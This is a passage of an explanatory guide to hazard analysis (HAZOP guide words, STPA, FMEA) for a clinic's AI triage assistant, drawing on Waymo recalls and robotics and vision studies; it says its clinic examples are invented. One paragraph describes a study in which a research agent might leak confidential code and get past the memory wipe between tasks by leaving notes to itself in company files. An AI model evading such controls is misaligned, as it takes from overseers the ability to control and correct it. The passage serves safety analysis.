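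More Waymo cars entered construction zones after the June update, and in November 2026 California barred the company from its freeways, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo halted freeway driving across the country and issued another recall over closed lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

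In an earlier recall, upstream software changed an input while the road stayed the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's system predicts what other road users will do. An existing feature, which the release didn't change, used these predictions to stop the cars from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking it, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations, and Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

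More cars passed school buses after that. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November NHTSA began looking into whether the fix had failed, because most of the known violations came after it. The later cases may have a different cause. Either way, a team shouldn't delete an event from its list just because someone has released a fix.

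Rare situations also become frequent when a system is used a lot. In 2025 Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, so an event that occurs once in a million miles would happen about twice a week. After a single school bus incident, NHTSA cited that mileage when it judged that similar incidents had probably happened already.

Waymo handled a third problem by restricting where its cars could go. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Its error was in how it responded to the hazard. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy. Narrowing the application boundary made people safer here because the cars did stay away.

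### Whether broad training helps

A large language model is trained on far more varied text than any sepsis model. This should help most with inputs that are new to the clinic but common elsewhere. For example, the training text probably includes many passages about blood oxygen readings, even if no patient at the clinic has ever sent one.

Broad training could also reduce the effect of a changing mix by narrowing the gap in error rates between groups. If the assistant's error rate for infants were 2% instead of 10%, the rise in their share from 5% to 30% would increase the overall rate only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But a model can't have learned about an insulin recall or an outbreak that began after its training. The clinic has to add such facts to the standing instructions, and that may not be enough. In the medication tests by Hou and colleagues described earlier, models often mentioned a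 changed fact but still gave the same answer.

The sepsis models and Waymo's cars are not general-purpose language models, so these cases don't show how much broad training has reduced the problem, but they do give reason for caution. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before any of the failures described above, but that experience did not prepare it for every closed lane. The clinic should assume that its assistant has weak spots until it has tested the assistant separately for each group and setting.

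### Questions for finding likely shifts

The clinic's team puts eight questions to the receptionist, the nurse, the IT staff and the local pharmacist, because the people who know the answers often work outside the team.

| Question | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| Where will people use the system that supplied no test messages? | A new branch beside a university, where many patients live alone and write in a second language |
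| Which groups of users are growing? | Parents of infants |
| What varies with the season, the day or the hour? | Flu and carbon monoxide poisoning in winter, heatstroke in summer, and messages sent at night when the clinic is closed |
| Which new devices will people use? | Watches, and blood sugar monitors that report in different units |
| Who can change the right answer? | The medicines regulator, drug manufacturers, authors of clinical guidelines |
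| Which other software affects the input? | The records system, and dictation and autocorrect on patients' phones |
| How might people change what they write? | They learn which words bring a nurse, or send only keywords |
| What has never happened here but could? | A meningitis outbreak, contaminated tap water, a chemical leak |

The team lists infants first because messages about them are already increasing and the assistant handles these messages badly. Until the assistant's error rate on them falls, every message about a child under one goes to the nurse.

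Changes in the right answer come next. They can affect many patients within a day, even if nothing in the messages looks unusual. The clinic names one person to read safety alerts about medicines and notices of local outbreaks. That person adds each relevant fact to the standing instructions, then uses a few test messages to check that the labels have changed. If they haven't, the filter can send the nurse any message that mentions the drug or symptom.

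For the university branch, the team follows Wong and colleagues' advice to hospitals to test a model locally. For a month, the assistant labels the branch's messages without showing anyone the results, while a nurse sorts the same messages by hand. The trial should run in October, when the students are there, because an August trial would mostly test the assistant on messages from staff.

Messages containing only device readings go to the nurse, since the team has no test data for them. The team can't predict how patients will adapt to the assistant, so it records one general event, in which a patient sends a few keywords and omits the danger sign. It will add more specific events if it finds them through monitoring. The team excludes the chemical leak because there is no factory or major road nearby, and writes that reason beside the entry in case one is built.

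## Deriving events with guide words

The clinic's lists come from published studies and questions to its staff, so they mostly contain changes people have already noticed. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a way to look for others. Analysts divide a system into parts and combine each part with a fixed set of guide words, short prompts such as "more", "late" or "part of". Each combination stands for a possible departure from what the designers intended, and the analysts ask what it would mean in practice and whom it could hurt.

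Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1970s. In a chemical plant, "more" with temperature means that something is too hot, and "reverse" with flow means that the product is running backwards. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapted the method to robots that work close to people.

### The procedure

1. **Model the flow of information.** The analysts draw the route from the outside world to the person who acts on the output. At the clinic, it runs from the patient's illness through the phone, the app and the model to the patient's or the nurse's screen.
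2. **Split the route into parts.** The clinic's inputs have three: the message, the records and the standing instructions.
3. **Name each part's parameters**, the features that can vary. For the records, these are the patient's age and medicines.
4. **Apply every guide word to every parameter**, including the combinations that look unpromising.
5. **Write a meaning, a consequence and a hazard.** For "no" and age, the meaning could be that a newborn's record has no date of birth yet. The consequence is that the model receives the message without an age. The hazard is that a feverish newborn is at home with advice meant for an adult.
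6. **Merge the results.** Several analysts do the fourth and fifth steps separately, then compare what they wrote.

The table shows the eleven guide words in Guiochet's list, which follows the international standard for these studies. Most of the camera examples come from *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015), which applied the method to computer vision (software that interprets images).

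| Guide word | Meaning | Example for a camera system |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the designers intended happens | A surface reflects no light |
| More | The amount is too large | A lamp is brighter than expected |
| Less | The amount is too small | The exposure is too short |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Two lights shine on the same object |
| Part of | Only some of it happens | One object hides part of another |
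| Reverse | The opposite happens | A light source casts a shadow |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | A lamp projects an unexpected pattern |
| Early, late | The time is wrong by the clock | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Before, after | The order is wrong | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |

Two guide words can give very different results for the same parameter. One of Guiochet's projects, MIRAS, was a robotic walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. Before the robot starts, its battery must hold enough charge to finish the job. For the guide word "no", the analyst wrote that the robot starts on a low battery and stops partway, and the patient falls. The analyst recommended relying on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. For "other than", the battery holds enough charge, but the robot registers it as too low and does not start. This only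 confuses the patient, so the analyst made no recommendation.

### A year's work on computer vision

*CV-HAZOP* is the fullest published application of the method to machine perception. Zendel and colleagues modelled how light carries information from its source, through a medium such as air or fog, to objects and then to a camera, where it becomes data for a program. They split this route into seven parts with 52 parameters in all. They took the seven most basic guide words and added ten (counting each pair of opposites as one) for space and time, such as "close", "behind" and "faster".

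The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three people covered each part, and a combination stayed in if any of them found a sensible meaning for it. The resulting checklist had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. Nine experts spent a year on the work, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

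The entries describe triggering conditions, which the paper calls visual hazards. For example, "no" combined with an object's texture gives a uniform surface, such as a blank wall. This is a problem for stereo vision, in which a program works out distances by finding the same point in the pictures from two cameras, because every point on the wall looks like its neighbours. "Close" combined with reflectance gives a mirror that is nearer than expected, so the program may treat the reflected scene as real.

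Six experts then went through the checklist for stereo vision. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the existing test images alone. Next they looked for the 289 relevant hazards in three standard sets of test images and counted a hazard if it appeared at least once.

| Test set | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of the 289 |
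|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if no hazard appeared in more than one set, the three sets would contain only 167 of the 289, so at least 122 were missing from all three. KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards. A clinic that doubles its test set by copying more ordinary messages from its files can expect a similarly small gain in hazards covered.

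**Did the flagged areas really cause errors?** Zendel and colleagues tested this by masking the images. The experts had outlined the areas where they saw a hazard. Six stereo programs then processed the images, and the researchers counted the share of pixels where the result was off by more than two pixels. They did this four times, each time counting only the pixels inside one of these masks:

- the outlined areas themselves
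- boxes of the same size in the same places
- boxes of the same size in random places
- nearly the whole image

The outlined areas had higher error rates than the whole image for every program and every test set. The rates were 1.47 to 1.97 times as high on Middlebury 2014 and 1.15 to 1.95 times as high on Middlebury 2006. Small size alone doesn't explain this, because the random boxes had about the same error rates as the whole image. The boxes in the same places as the outlines had error rates close to those of the outlines, though most outlines had somewhat more errors.

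The results for KITTI were erratic, with ratios from 1.05 to 2.23. The researchers needed the true distance to check a program's answer, and for KITTI a laser scanner had measured it. Reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials also interfere with the scanner, so the data were sparsest in the outlined areas that the experiment was testing, where only 37% of the pixels had a true distance.

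The experiment is good evidence that the flagged situations are hard for these programs. It is weaker evidence that the guide words help, because no second group of experts marked difficult areas without the checklist. Most of the hazards the experts found involved too much or too little light, little texture, or one object hiding another, and a specialist could probably have named those from memory. The less obvious entries, where guide words should help most, were often missing from the test sets, so the experiment couldn't check them.

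A comparison in Guiochet's paper comes closer to testing the guide words themselves. In a workshop on the MIRAS robot, a safety analyst and robotics experts listed six hazards without doing a full HAZOP. An analyst using guide words later found those six and ten more, including a robot that gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The difference is large, but it can't all be attributed to the guide words, because the analyst also had detailed diagrams of how patients would use the robot and may have known the workshop's results.

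Later work used the vision checklist to improve test sets. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017) applied a version of it to five stereo datasets and nine programs, confirmed that images with hazards tended to be difficult, and listed missing test cases. *WildDash* (2018), a test set for self-driving cars, labels each image with the hazards in it and scores programs separately for each hazard. By the time of Zendel's thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, the checklist had more than 1,000 entries. The clinic can copy the labelling with little effort. If testers mark each test message with its candidate event, they can see which events have no test messages.

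### What recordings of real roads added

*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) applies guide words to the world outside the system. Its method, GOBI, starts from an ontology, here an organised catalogue of everything a car might meet on or near a road. Analysts combine the ontology's elements with dozens of guide words chosen for unusual situations, such as "unsecured", "illegal" and "exploding". Combining "exploding" with "manhole" produces a real event, however absurd it sounds. The New York City Fire Department sent crews to manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018.

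After this first pass, Czarnecki searched the internet for recordings of each condition, mainly from dashboard cameras. People share footage of strange events far more readily than of uneventful drives, so the recordings contained many conditions that were not yet on the list. Each new condition could also supply a new road element or guide word to combine with the rest. The catalogue now has 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. About 100 of the conditions came from the first pass, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to generate candidates, and the other 250 or so came from the recordings.

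Guide words alone produced less than a third of the list, even with a detailed catalogue and help from language models. One reason is that a guide word can only modify something already in the catalogue. For example, robotaxis have driven over pressurised hoses that emergency crews had laid across the road. No guide word combined with "car" or "traffic sign" leads to that event, because someone first has to think of adding hoses to the catalogue.

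The proportion probably exaggerates the weakness of guide words. The recordings came second, so they were credited only with what the first pass had missed, and nobody measured how much a longer first pass would have found. Czarnecki also split some conditions finely, with separate catalogue entries for bouncing, damaged and partly dislodged manhole covers. An analyst working from guide words might have written a single entry for all three.

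Recordings also miss some events. Czarnecki notes that many videos show people riding on the outside of moving cars, but hardly anyone films an earthquake while crossing a bridge. An analyst using a list of guide words can think of the earthquake even if no recording shows one.

The clinic should therefore start with guide words, then read real messages and incident reports, and return to the guide words whenever it finds a new kind of input. Suppose the nurse finds that some women report the result of a home pregnancy test. The team then adds "home test result" as a parameter and applies every guide word to it. With "early", a woman could get a negative result because she took the test too soon. With "part of", her message could mention the test but not the result.

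### Analysing the model's development

A diagram of the finished system leaves out how its developers built the model. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adds the development process to the analysis with HILLS, a method that applies guide words at three levels. The paper's example is an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock.

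- **The whole system.** "No" combined with the camera's data means that the robot receives no images, and the current may carry it into an unsafe area.
- **The model's development.** "Wrong" combined with labelling means that people gave training images the wrong labels, which makes the model less accurate.
- **The inside of the model.** "Wrong" combined with the layers that pick out features of an image can point to an unsuitable setting in those layers.

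Faults at the two lower levels can't injure anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call them latent hazards and look for the events they could cause at the level of the whole system. They also suggest skipping analysis of the model's internals if measures at the higher levels already deal with every hazard. That suits the clinic, which rents a commercial model and can't see inside it. At the development level, the clinic can still examine the standing instructions and test messages it contributed.

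Qi and colleagues introduced new guide words, including "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which describes data that an attacker has altered. They worked through one example but did not measure whether using these words uncovers more hazards than using the existing ones. They describe the existing guide words as unproven for machine learning and the choice of words as quite subjective.

### Guide words for the clinic's inputs

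Nobody appears to have published a test of any set of guide words on the inputs of a language model. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among strategies for managing the risks of systems built on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that hazard analyses like HAZOP could prevent many kinds of harm from machine learning. However, it observes that most studies outside traditional safety fields such as self-driving cars only discuss how people might use these analyses.

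There is more experience with guide words in healthcare, though not with applying them to language models' inputs. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* cites two earlier groups that based safety analyses of AI systems on HAZOP. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* applied guide words to the route patients take through an emergency department. It treats the words as prompts and encourages teams to check whether each one is relevant and to borrow others. Strict analyses distinguish a deviation from its causes, but this requires a precise model of the system, and staff seldom document clinical services that precisely.

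The clinic takes the same relaxed approach with the eleven standard guide words, as no set has a better record for text. It names ten parameters:

- **Message:** symptoms, course of the illness, doses taken, person described, time sent, order of messages
- **Records:** age, medicines
- **Standing instructions:** labelling rules, safety alerts

Ten parameters and eleven guide words give 110 combinations. One analyst spending five minutes on each needs about nine hours. The table shows twelve of the combinations, with invented events.

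| Part of the input | Guide word | Deviation | Wrong output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | No | A woman having an asthma attack manages to type only "help" | *Self-care*, because the message mentions no illness | She stops breathing before anyone reads it |
| Symptoms | Part of | The app cuts off a long message about back pain, and the last line, "my legs have gone numb", is lost | *Appointment* | Permanent nerve damage |
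| Course of the illness | Reverse | A boy's severe stomach pain suddenly eases because his appendix has burst | *Self-care*, because he seems better | A life-threatening infection |
| Doses taken | More | A man with toothache mentions that he has taken 20 paracetamol tablets since yesterday | *Appointment*, for the tooth | Liver failure |
| Time sent | Late | A phone without signal sends a message about a swallowed battery eight hours after the father wrote it | None; *emergency* is right but too late | The battery burns the child's throat |
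| Age | No | A newborn's record has no date of birth yet | *Self-care* for a fever | Treatment for sepsis starts too late |
| Age | Reverse | A clerk swaps two digits, and a woman of 71 becomes 17 | *Self-care* for sudden breathlessness, which the model puts down to anxiety | She dies of a blood clot in the lung |
| Medicines | As well as | The list still includes a tablet that the patient stopped taking years ago | *Appointment*, because the model blames that tablet for his dizziness | A stroke goes untreated |
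| Safety alerts | More | Forty old alerts fill the standing instructions, and the model overlooks the one about faulty insulin pens | *Appointment* for high blood sugar | A diabetic coma |
| Safety alerts | Late | Nobody removes the meningitis alert until three months after the outbreak | *Emergency* for harmless rashes | Ambulances reach other patients late |
| Time sent | Part of | Rejected: no meaning | – | – |
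| Order of messages | Reverse | Rejected for now: two messages arrive in the wrong order, but the assistant reads each one alone | – | – |

The swallowed battery is on the list although the model's label is correct. A better model wouldn't help that child, but the app could show the father the emergency number and a notice that his message hasn't been sent. The missing date of birth is more serious than it looks, because without an age the app can't identify the message as one for the nurse. The overload of safety alerts results from another of the team's own remedies, which was to add each new alert to the standing instructions. None of these three events was on the clinic's earlier lists.

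Combining "reverse" with age shows why the analysts should work separately at first. The receptionist rejected the combination because an age has no opposite, but the nurse found a meaning for it after remembering a patient whose date of birth somebody had mistyped. As in *CV-HAZOP*, one sensible meaning is enough to keep a combination. If they had worked through the table together, the receptionist might have said "no meaning" first and the nurse might have agreed.

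Analysts who can't think of a meaning for a guide word can consult a list of known faults. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) lists a defect in which a conversation grows so long that the system silently drops the oldest text. The clinic's assistant has no long conversations, but an analyst who reads this entry might ask what the app does with a very long message.

When the analysts merge their tables, many rows describe the same event. A blank date of birth and another patient's date of birth come from different guide words, but both can lead the assistant to treat a baby as an adult, so the team records one candidate event with two triggers. Guiochet points out that as long as someone finds a hazard, it makes no real difference which guide word led them to it.

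The rejected rows stay in the file, each with the reason it was rejected. The order of messages will matter once the clinic adds follow-up questions, because "It's gone" and "It's back, and worse" mean something different in the opposite order.

### How a study goes wrong

**Too many combinations.** The number of combinations is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of guide words. If the clinic went from 10 parameters to 15 and from 11 guide words to 15, it would have 225 combinations instead of 110. When a team has too many to consider carefully, the early rows of the table describe particular patients and injuries, later rows repeat "wrong label, patient harmed", and some parameters near the end have only rejections. The team should then remove guide words that keep producing the same events, and start the next session with the parameters it reached last.

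A large table is not always a problem. Guiochet reports on three robot projects in which a single analyst did each study in less than half a month of work. The first three columns of figures cover only the messages that people and robots exchange, such as a push on the handles, while the last covers the whole study.

| Project | Combinations examined | Given a meaning | Led to a recommendation | Hazards in the whole study |
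|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS (factory robot) | 1,397 | 589 (42%) | 274 | 21 |
| MIRAS (walking frame) | 676 | 163 (24%) | 85 | 16 |
| SAPHARI (factory robot) | 2,196 | 87 (4%) | 36 | 28 |

**Dependence on the analysts.** The two factory robots were similar, each with an arm on a mobile base, but one analyst found a meaning for 42% of the combinations and the other for 4%. Differences between the robots' tasks may explain some of this tenfold gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, so the analysts probably had different ideas of what deserved an entry. The analyst who rejected the most combinations still had the longest list of hazards, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove the work was poor.

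At the clinic, this dependence would show when two analysts compare their tables and find few events in common, or when nearly all the events reflect one person's job. A software developer will tend to write about blank fields and messages that the app has cut off, and a nurse about misleading symptoms. The clinic needs both. A language model can suggest extra meanings, but it shouldn't replace an analyst, since four older models that ran whole studies alone scored only 0.19 to 0.37 for valid scenarios in a test by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*

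Analysts can only examine the parts of the system that their diagram shows, so an incomplete diagram can lead them to miss or misjudge harmful events. If it shows the patient's message going straight to the model, they won't ask whether the app cuts messages off. If it ends at the label, they can't judge how serious an error is. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of a self-driving bus, criticises ordinary HAZOP for this second problem. A team may underrate a fault that later parts of the system don't correct, or overrate one that they do. For example, a false *emergency* and a false *self-care* look equally bad if the diagram ends at the label, although only the first reaches the nurse straight away.

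Circumstances are also easy to leave out. Guiochet concedes that the robot diagrams didn't record conditions such as lighting, which can change a deviation's consequences. At the clinic, the same wrong label can do more harm at night, when no nurse is there to notice it.

The nurse and the receptionist can find some of these omissions by following a real message through the diagram and pointing out every step the diagram lacks. The team can also take an event it already knows about and check whether any combination of guide word and parameter would have led to it. The clinic tries this with the man who described his heart attack as a tight band round his ribs. Combining "other than" with symptoms leads the analysts to consider different symptoms, but the man had described the same symptoms in different words. None of the ten parameters covers wording, so the study would probably have missed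 the event that made the clinic start its list.

The team adds wording as an eleventh parameter and applies the guide words to it. "Other than" now leads to the tight band event. "As well as" leads to a new one, in which a woman writes mostly in English but describes her chest pain in Polish. The app's language check passes the message because most of it is in English, the filter finds none of its phrases, and the model labels the message using only the English part.

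## Working backwards from harms and forwards from failures

A guide-word study starts from the inputs, so it can only find events that involve a part of the input somebody thought to list. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part that might fail and works forwards to the people it could hurt.

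### STPA in four steps

STPA grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, in the early 2000s. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person or program that decides what to do and gives orders, called control actions. The controlled process is whatever those orders affect, and feedback is information about its state. A thermostat, for example, controls a boiler and gets its feedback from the air around it. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermostat, the room stays cold even though nothing is broken.

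The analysis has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The team lists both, then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "a clinician must know about every patient who has an emergency".
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what gives each order, and what feedback they have when they give it. According to Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, a typical diagram for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, and a useful one can have fewer.
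3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each order, the team asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Build loss scenarios.** The team works out why a controller might give that unsafe order, or why a safe order might have no effect.

For the third step, *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) lists four ways an order can be unsafe. The table applies them to the clinic assistant's *emergency* label, with invented examples.

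| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it is needed | A patient with a heart attack gets *self-care* |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | A false *emergency* takes an ambulance away from someone else |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The alert waits on the nurse's screen behind twenty false ones |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The alert disappears when the nurse opens another patient's record |

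The assistant gets its feedback about the patient from the message and the records, so a change in input is a change in feedback. In the fourth step, Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for causes in four places, and input changes belong to two of them.

| Where the fault lies | Why a patient with an emergency might not get help |
|---|---|
| The feedback | A content change: she reports her dizziness but not the weakness in her arm |
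| The controller's judgement | A phrasing change: her message is accurate, but the model misreads her everyday words. Or a distribution shift: an outbreak has made her rash more dangerous, and the model doesn't know about it |
| The route from controller to process | The label is right, but the alert never appears on the nurse's screen |
| The controlled process | She reads the instruction to call an ambulance and decides that the app is overreacting |

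*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) divides bad feedback into wrong, delayed, incomplete and missing. An analyst who checks only for these four types will miss changes in phrasing, because the information in a reworded message is correct. For every unsafe action, the analyst also has to ask why the controller would take it even with accurate information.

The same method works for agents, which can take many more actions than the clinic's assistant. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. The safeguards around the agent are also controllers, so the analysis asks the same questions about them. For example, software wipes the agent's memory between tasks, but the wipe fails if the agent has saved notes to itself in the company's files. A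 human auditor may also wrongly report that malicious work is trustworthy. Mylius followed up only four unsafe actions, as a demonstration.

### From a late emergency to its cause

The clinic's team begins with the loss it fears most, a patient who dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment for an emergency came too late. It works out the following chain, which is again a made-up example.

| Step | The clinic's answer |
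|---|---|
| Loss | A patient loses a leg because treatment came too late |
| Hazard | The patient has an emergency at home, and no clinician knows |
| Unsafe control action | The assistant gives *appointment* to a patient who needs an ambulance |
| Loss scenario | The patient's message is accurate, but the model misjudges it |
| Triggering condition | The patient asks for an appointment, and the model follows the request instead of the symptoms |
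| Missing safeguard | No clinician reads messages labelled *appointment* before the visit |

In the resulting candidate event, a woman writes on a Monday morning, "Could I get an appointment this week? My foot has gone cold and white and it really hurts." A blocked artery can cause these symptoms, and surgeons may have only hours to save the leg. The model labels the message *appointment*, the filter finds none of the phrases it searches for, and the receptionist books a visit for Thursday.

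The team discovered that a safeguard was missing when they drew the control structure. The *emergency* and *self-care* labels have arrows leading to the nurse, but the *appointment* queue has only one arrow, which leads to the receptionist. The clinic's earlier lists focused on *self-care* because it seemed the most dangerous label to assign wrongly, so nobody had noticed that a patient labelled *appointment* could wait for days without any clinical check.

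The team adds two constraints. The nurse must see each *appointment* message within an hour while the clinic is open, and a request for an appointment must not affect the label. Testers can check the second constraint with pairs of messages that describe the same symptoms, one with the request and one without.

### Google's experience with STPA

Google has published some of the most detailed accounts of STPA on software. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a significant outage in 2021 that began with a wrong input. Google limits the computing resources each internal service may use, and a program lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service and, working as designed, calculated a new limit below what the service needed. Google's engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop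 a bad cut, but the system did not notify anyone that a cut was pending. The cut took effect and caused the outage.

Engineers had paid more attention to how the program calculated limits than to where its figures came from. Holthaus reports the same pattern among other teams at Google, who design the path for orders carefully but spend little or no time on the path for feedback. The case illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence that STPA predicts outages, because this outage had already happened.

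Google's pilot of STPA has a similar limitation. Mylius quotes a 2021 report on it by Tim Falzone and John Thomas, one of the method's developers. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Falzone and Thomas conclude that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If they're right, the analysis would have been well worth the effort, but the people who made this estimate ran the pilot and already knew about the incidents.

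A later project offers better evidence, because Google hadn't yet built the system, which was to copy road closures from an outside supplier onto Google Maps. The software would compare each new file of closures with the previous one and add whatever was new. Suppose the second file includes a closure on 25th Street, and the request to add it to the map fails. The third file also includes the closure, so the comparison finds nothing new and the software never tries again. Drivers would keep getting directions through a closed street. The design was flawed because it worked only if the previous file matched the map.

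In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that an hour and a half with the developers revealed about three gaps in a design that everyone had been ready to approve. Klein and colleagues put the effort at 26 engineer-hours and estimate that fixing the faults after launch would have taken months. Their description of it as a case in which no component failed overstates the difference between STPA and older methods, because Klein's own explanation begins with a failed request. An engineer who asked "what if this request fails?" and followed the effects as far as the next file could have found the same flaw.

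### FMEA and its scores

FMEA is older than STPA and simpler to start. The team lists the system's parts or steps, writes down the ways each could fail, and follows each failure to its effects. It then gives three scores: severity (S) for how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) for how often the failure happens, and detection (D) for how likely it is that the failure gets past the present checks. A high detection score is bad. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

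RPN = S × O × D

Many teams score from 1 to 10, but the clinic uses 1 to 5 so that severity matches the five NHS levels, from minor to catastrophic. The entries below are invented.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Present check | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice pages | The app shows the wrong page for an infected cut | The wound takes three months to close | None | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
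| Model | It labels a heart attack described in everyday words *self-care* | Lasting damage to the heart | Phrase filter; nurse at five o'clock | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Phone dictation | It turns "can't feel my legs" into "can feel my legs" | Permanent nerve damage | None | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Records software | It sends an empty medicines list for every patient | Two patients on blood thinners die after head injuries | Weekly check by IT staff | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

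The heart attack scores 4 × 2 × 5 = 40. Severity is 4 because one patient suffers permanent harm. Detection is 5 because neither check catches such a message in time. The dictation error is a new candidate event, which the team found by asking how the patient's phone could fail.

The products put a slow-healing cut first and the deaths of two patients joint last. The problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could just as well number the five levels 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100, which keeps the same order. The products would become 50 for the cut, 200 for the heart attack, 100 for the dictation error and 400 for the medicines list. The medicines list would move from joint last to first and the cut from first to last, although nobody had changed their judgement of any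 event.

Multiplying the ratings also means that a one-point reduction lowers the product proportionally more when the rating is already low. Lowering occurrence from 2 to 1 halves the product, while lowering it from 5 to 4 reduces it by only a fifth. A team that wants smaller numbers therefore has a reason to work on failures it already considers rare.

The clinic keeps the three scores but doesn't multiply them. It sorts the rows by severity, then uses occurrence and detection to order rows with the same severity. This order only determines which events the team examines first, since a disaster that will almost never happen shouldn't permanently outrank a serious injury that happens every month. Once the team has measured how often events happen, it can replace its guesses with those measurements.

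### Does FMEA suit machine learning?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* objects to using FMEA for AI at all. It argues that engineers developed such methods for hardware, whose parts fail randomly at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and the fault remains until someone changes the design. Looking for failures part by part also misses problems caused by how the parts interact.

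Both criticisms apply at the clinic. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but a language model doesn't wear out. If it tends to misread "a tight band round my ribs", it will tend to do so for every patient who writes that. The occurrence score is then an estimate of how often patients use such words, and it goes out of date when the mix of patients changes.

The woman with the cold foot shows the problem with examining a system one part at a time. An FMEA would record the model's wrong label. It would probably find nothing wrong with the receptionist, who booked a visit as instructed, or with the nurse, who read every message the clinic gave her. But the design has no clinical check on *appointment* messages, and that fault doesn't belong to any one part.

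People who use FMEA for machine learning can partly answer this objection. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* cites several studies that applied FMEA or STPA to machine learning systems, and reports that these methods found a wider range of hazards than looser approaches and could be useful at every stage of development. That supports being systematic, but it doesn't justify the occurrence score. A stronger answer is that the first columns of the table don't assume randomness. "How could this fail, and what would happen then?" is a sensible question to ask about a language model too, and asking it at the clinic helped identify the dictation error. The objection is still a good reason to distrust the scores and to avoid relying on FMEA alone.

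### When to use each method

None of these sources compares STPA and FMEA on the same system, so the choice depends mostly on the work each method requires. STPA suits a system in which several people and programs make decisions, especially before the system is built, when a missing check is easy to add. FMEA suits a system with a clear sequence of parts. It is also useful when one part changes, because the team can redo only the rows for that part. The clinic uses STPA for its two worst losses, then runs a short FMEA on each piece of software that handles the message. After an update to the records system, it redoes only the rows for that system.

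STPA is harder to learn. Holthaus reports that only about half of the people who registered for Google's first three-day workshop attended, and that most of them liked it but never tried the method on their own systems. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe an audit of a government-funded project that had run for years without producing the expected results. They scored it against a March 2025 industry standard for STPA, and 57 of the 70 items got a zero, meaning the team hadn't addressed them at all. The engineers were talented, but they had no formal training in the method, no experienced person to guide them and no plan for reviewing the work.

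Thomas and Young conclude that the project carried out STPA badly and that the method was not to blame. They have an interest in that conclusion, since Thomas helped develop STPA and Young consults on it. The standard also didn't exist for part of the project. Still, a team that skips most of the steps can't tell whether the method works. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching and a first project with an experienced guide. They say the US Air Force followed this approach before flight-testing an aircraft flown by AI, and needed only one or two weeks.

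A small clinic may not have the resources for even that. It can still draw the control structure and check whether whoever makes each decision has the information they need. Google's trainers found that this step alone often revealed missing feedback.

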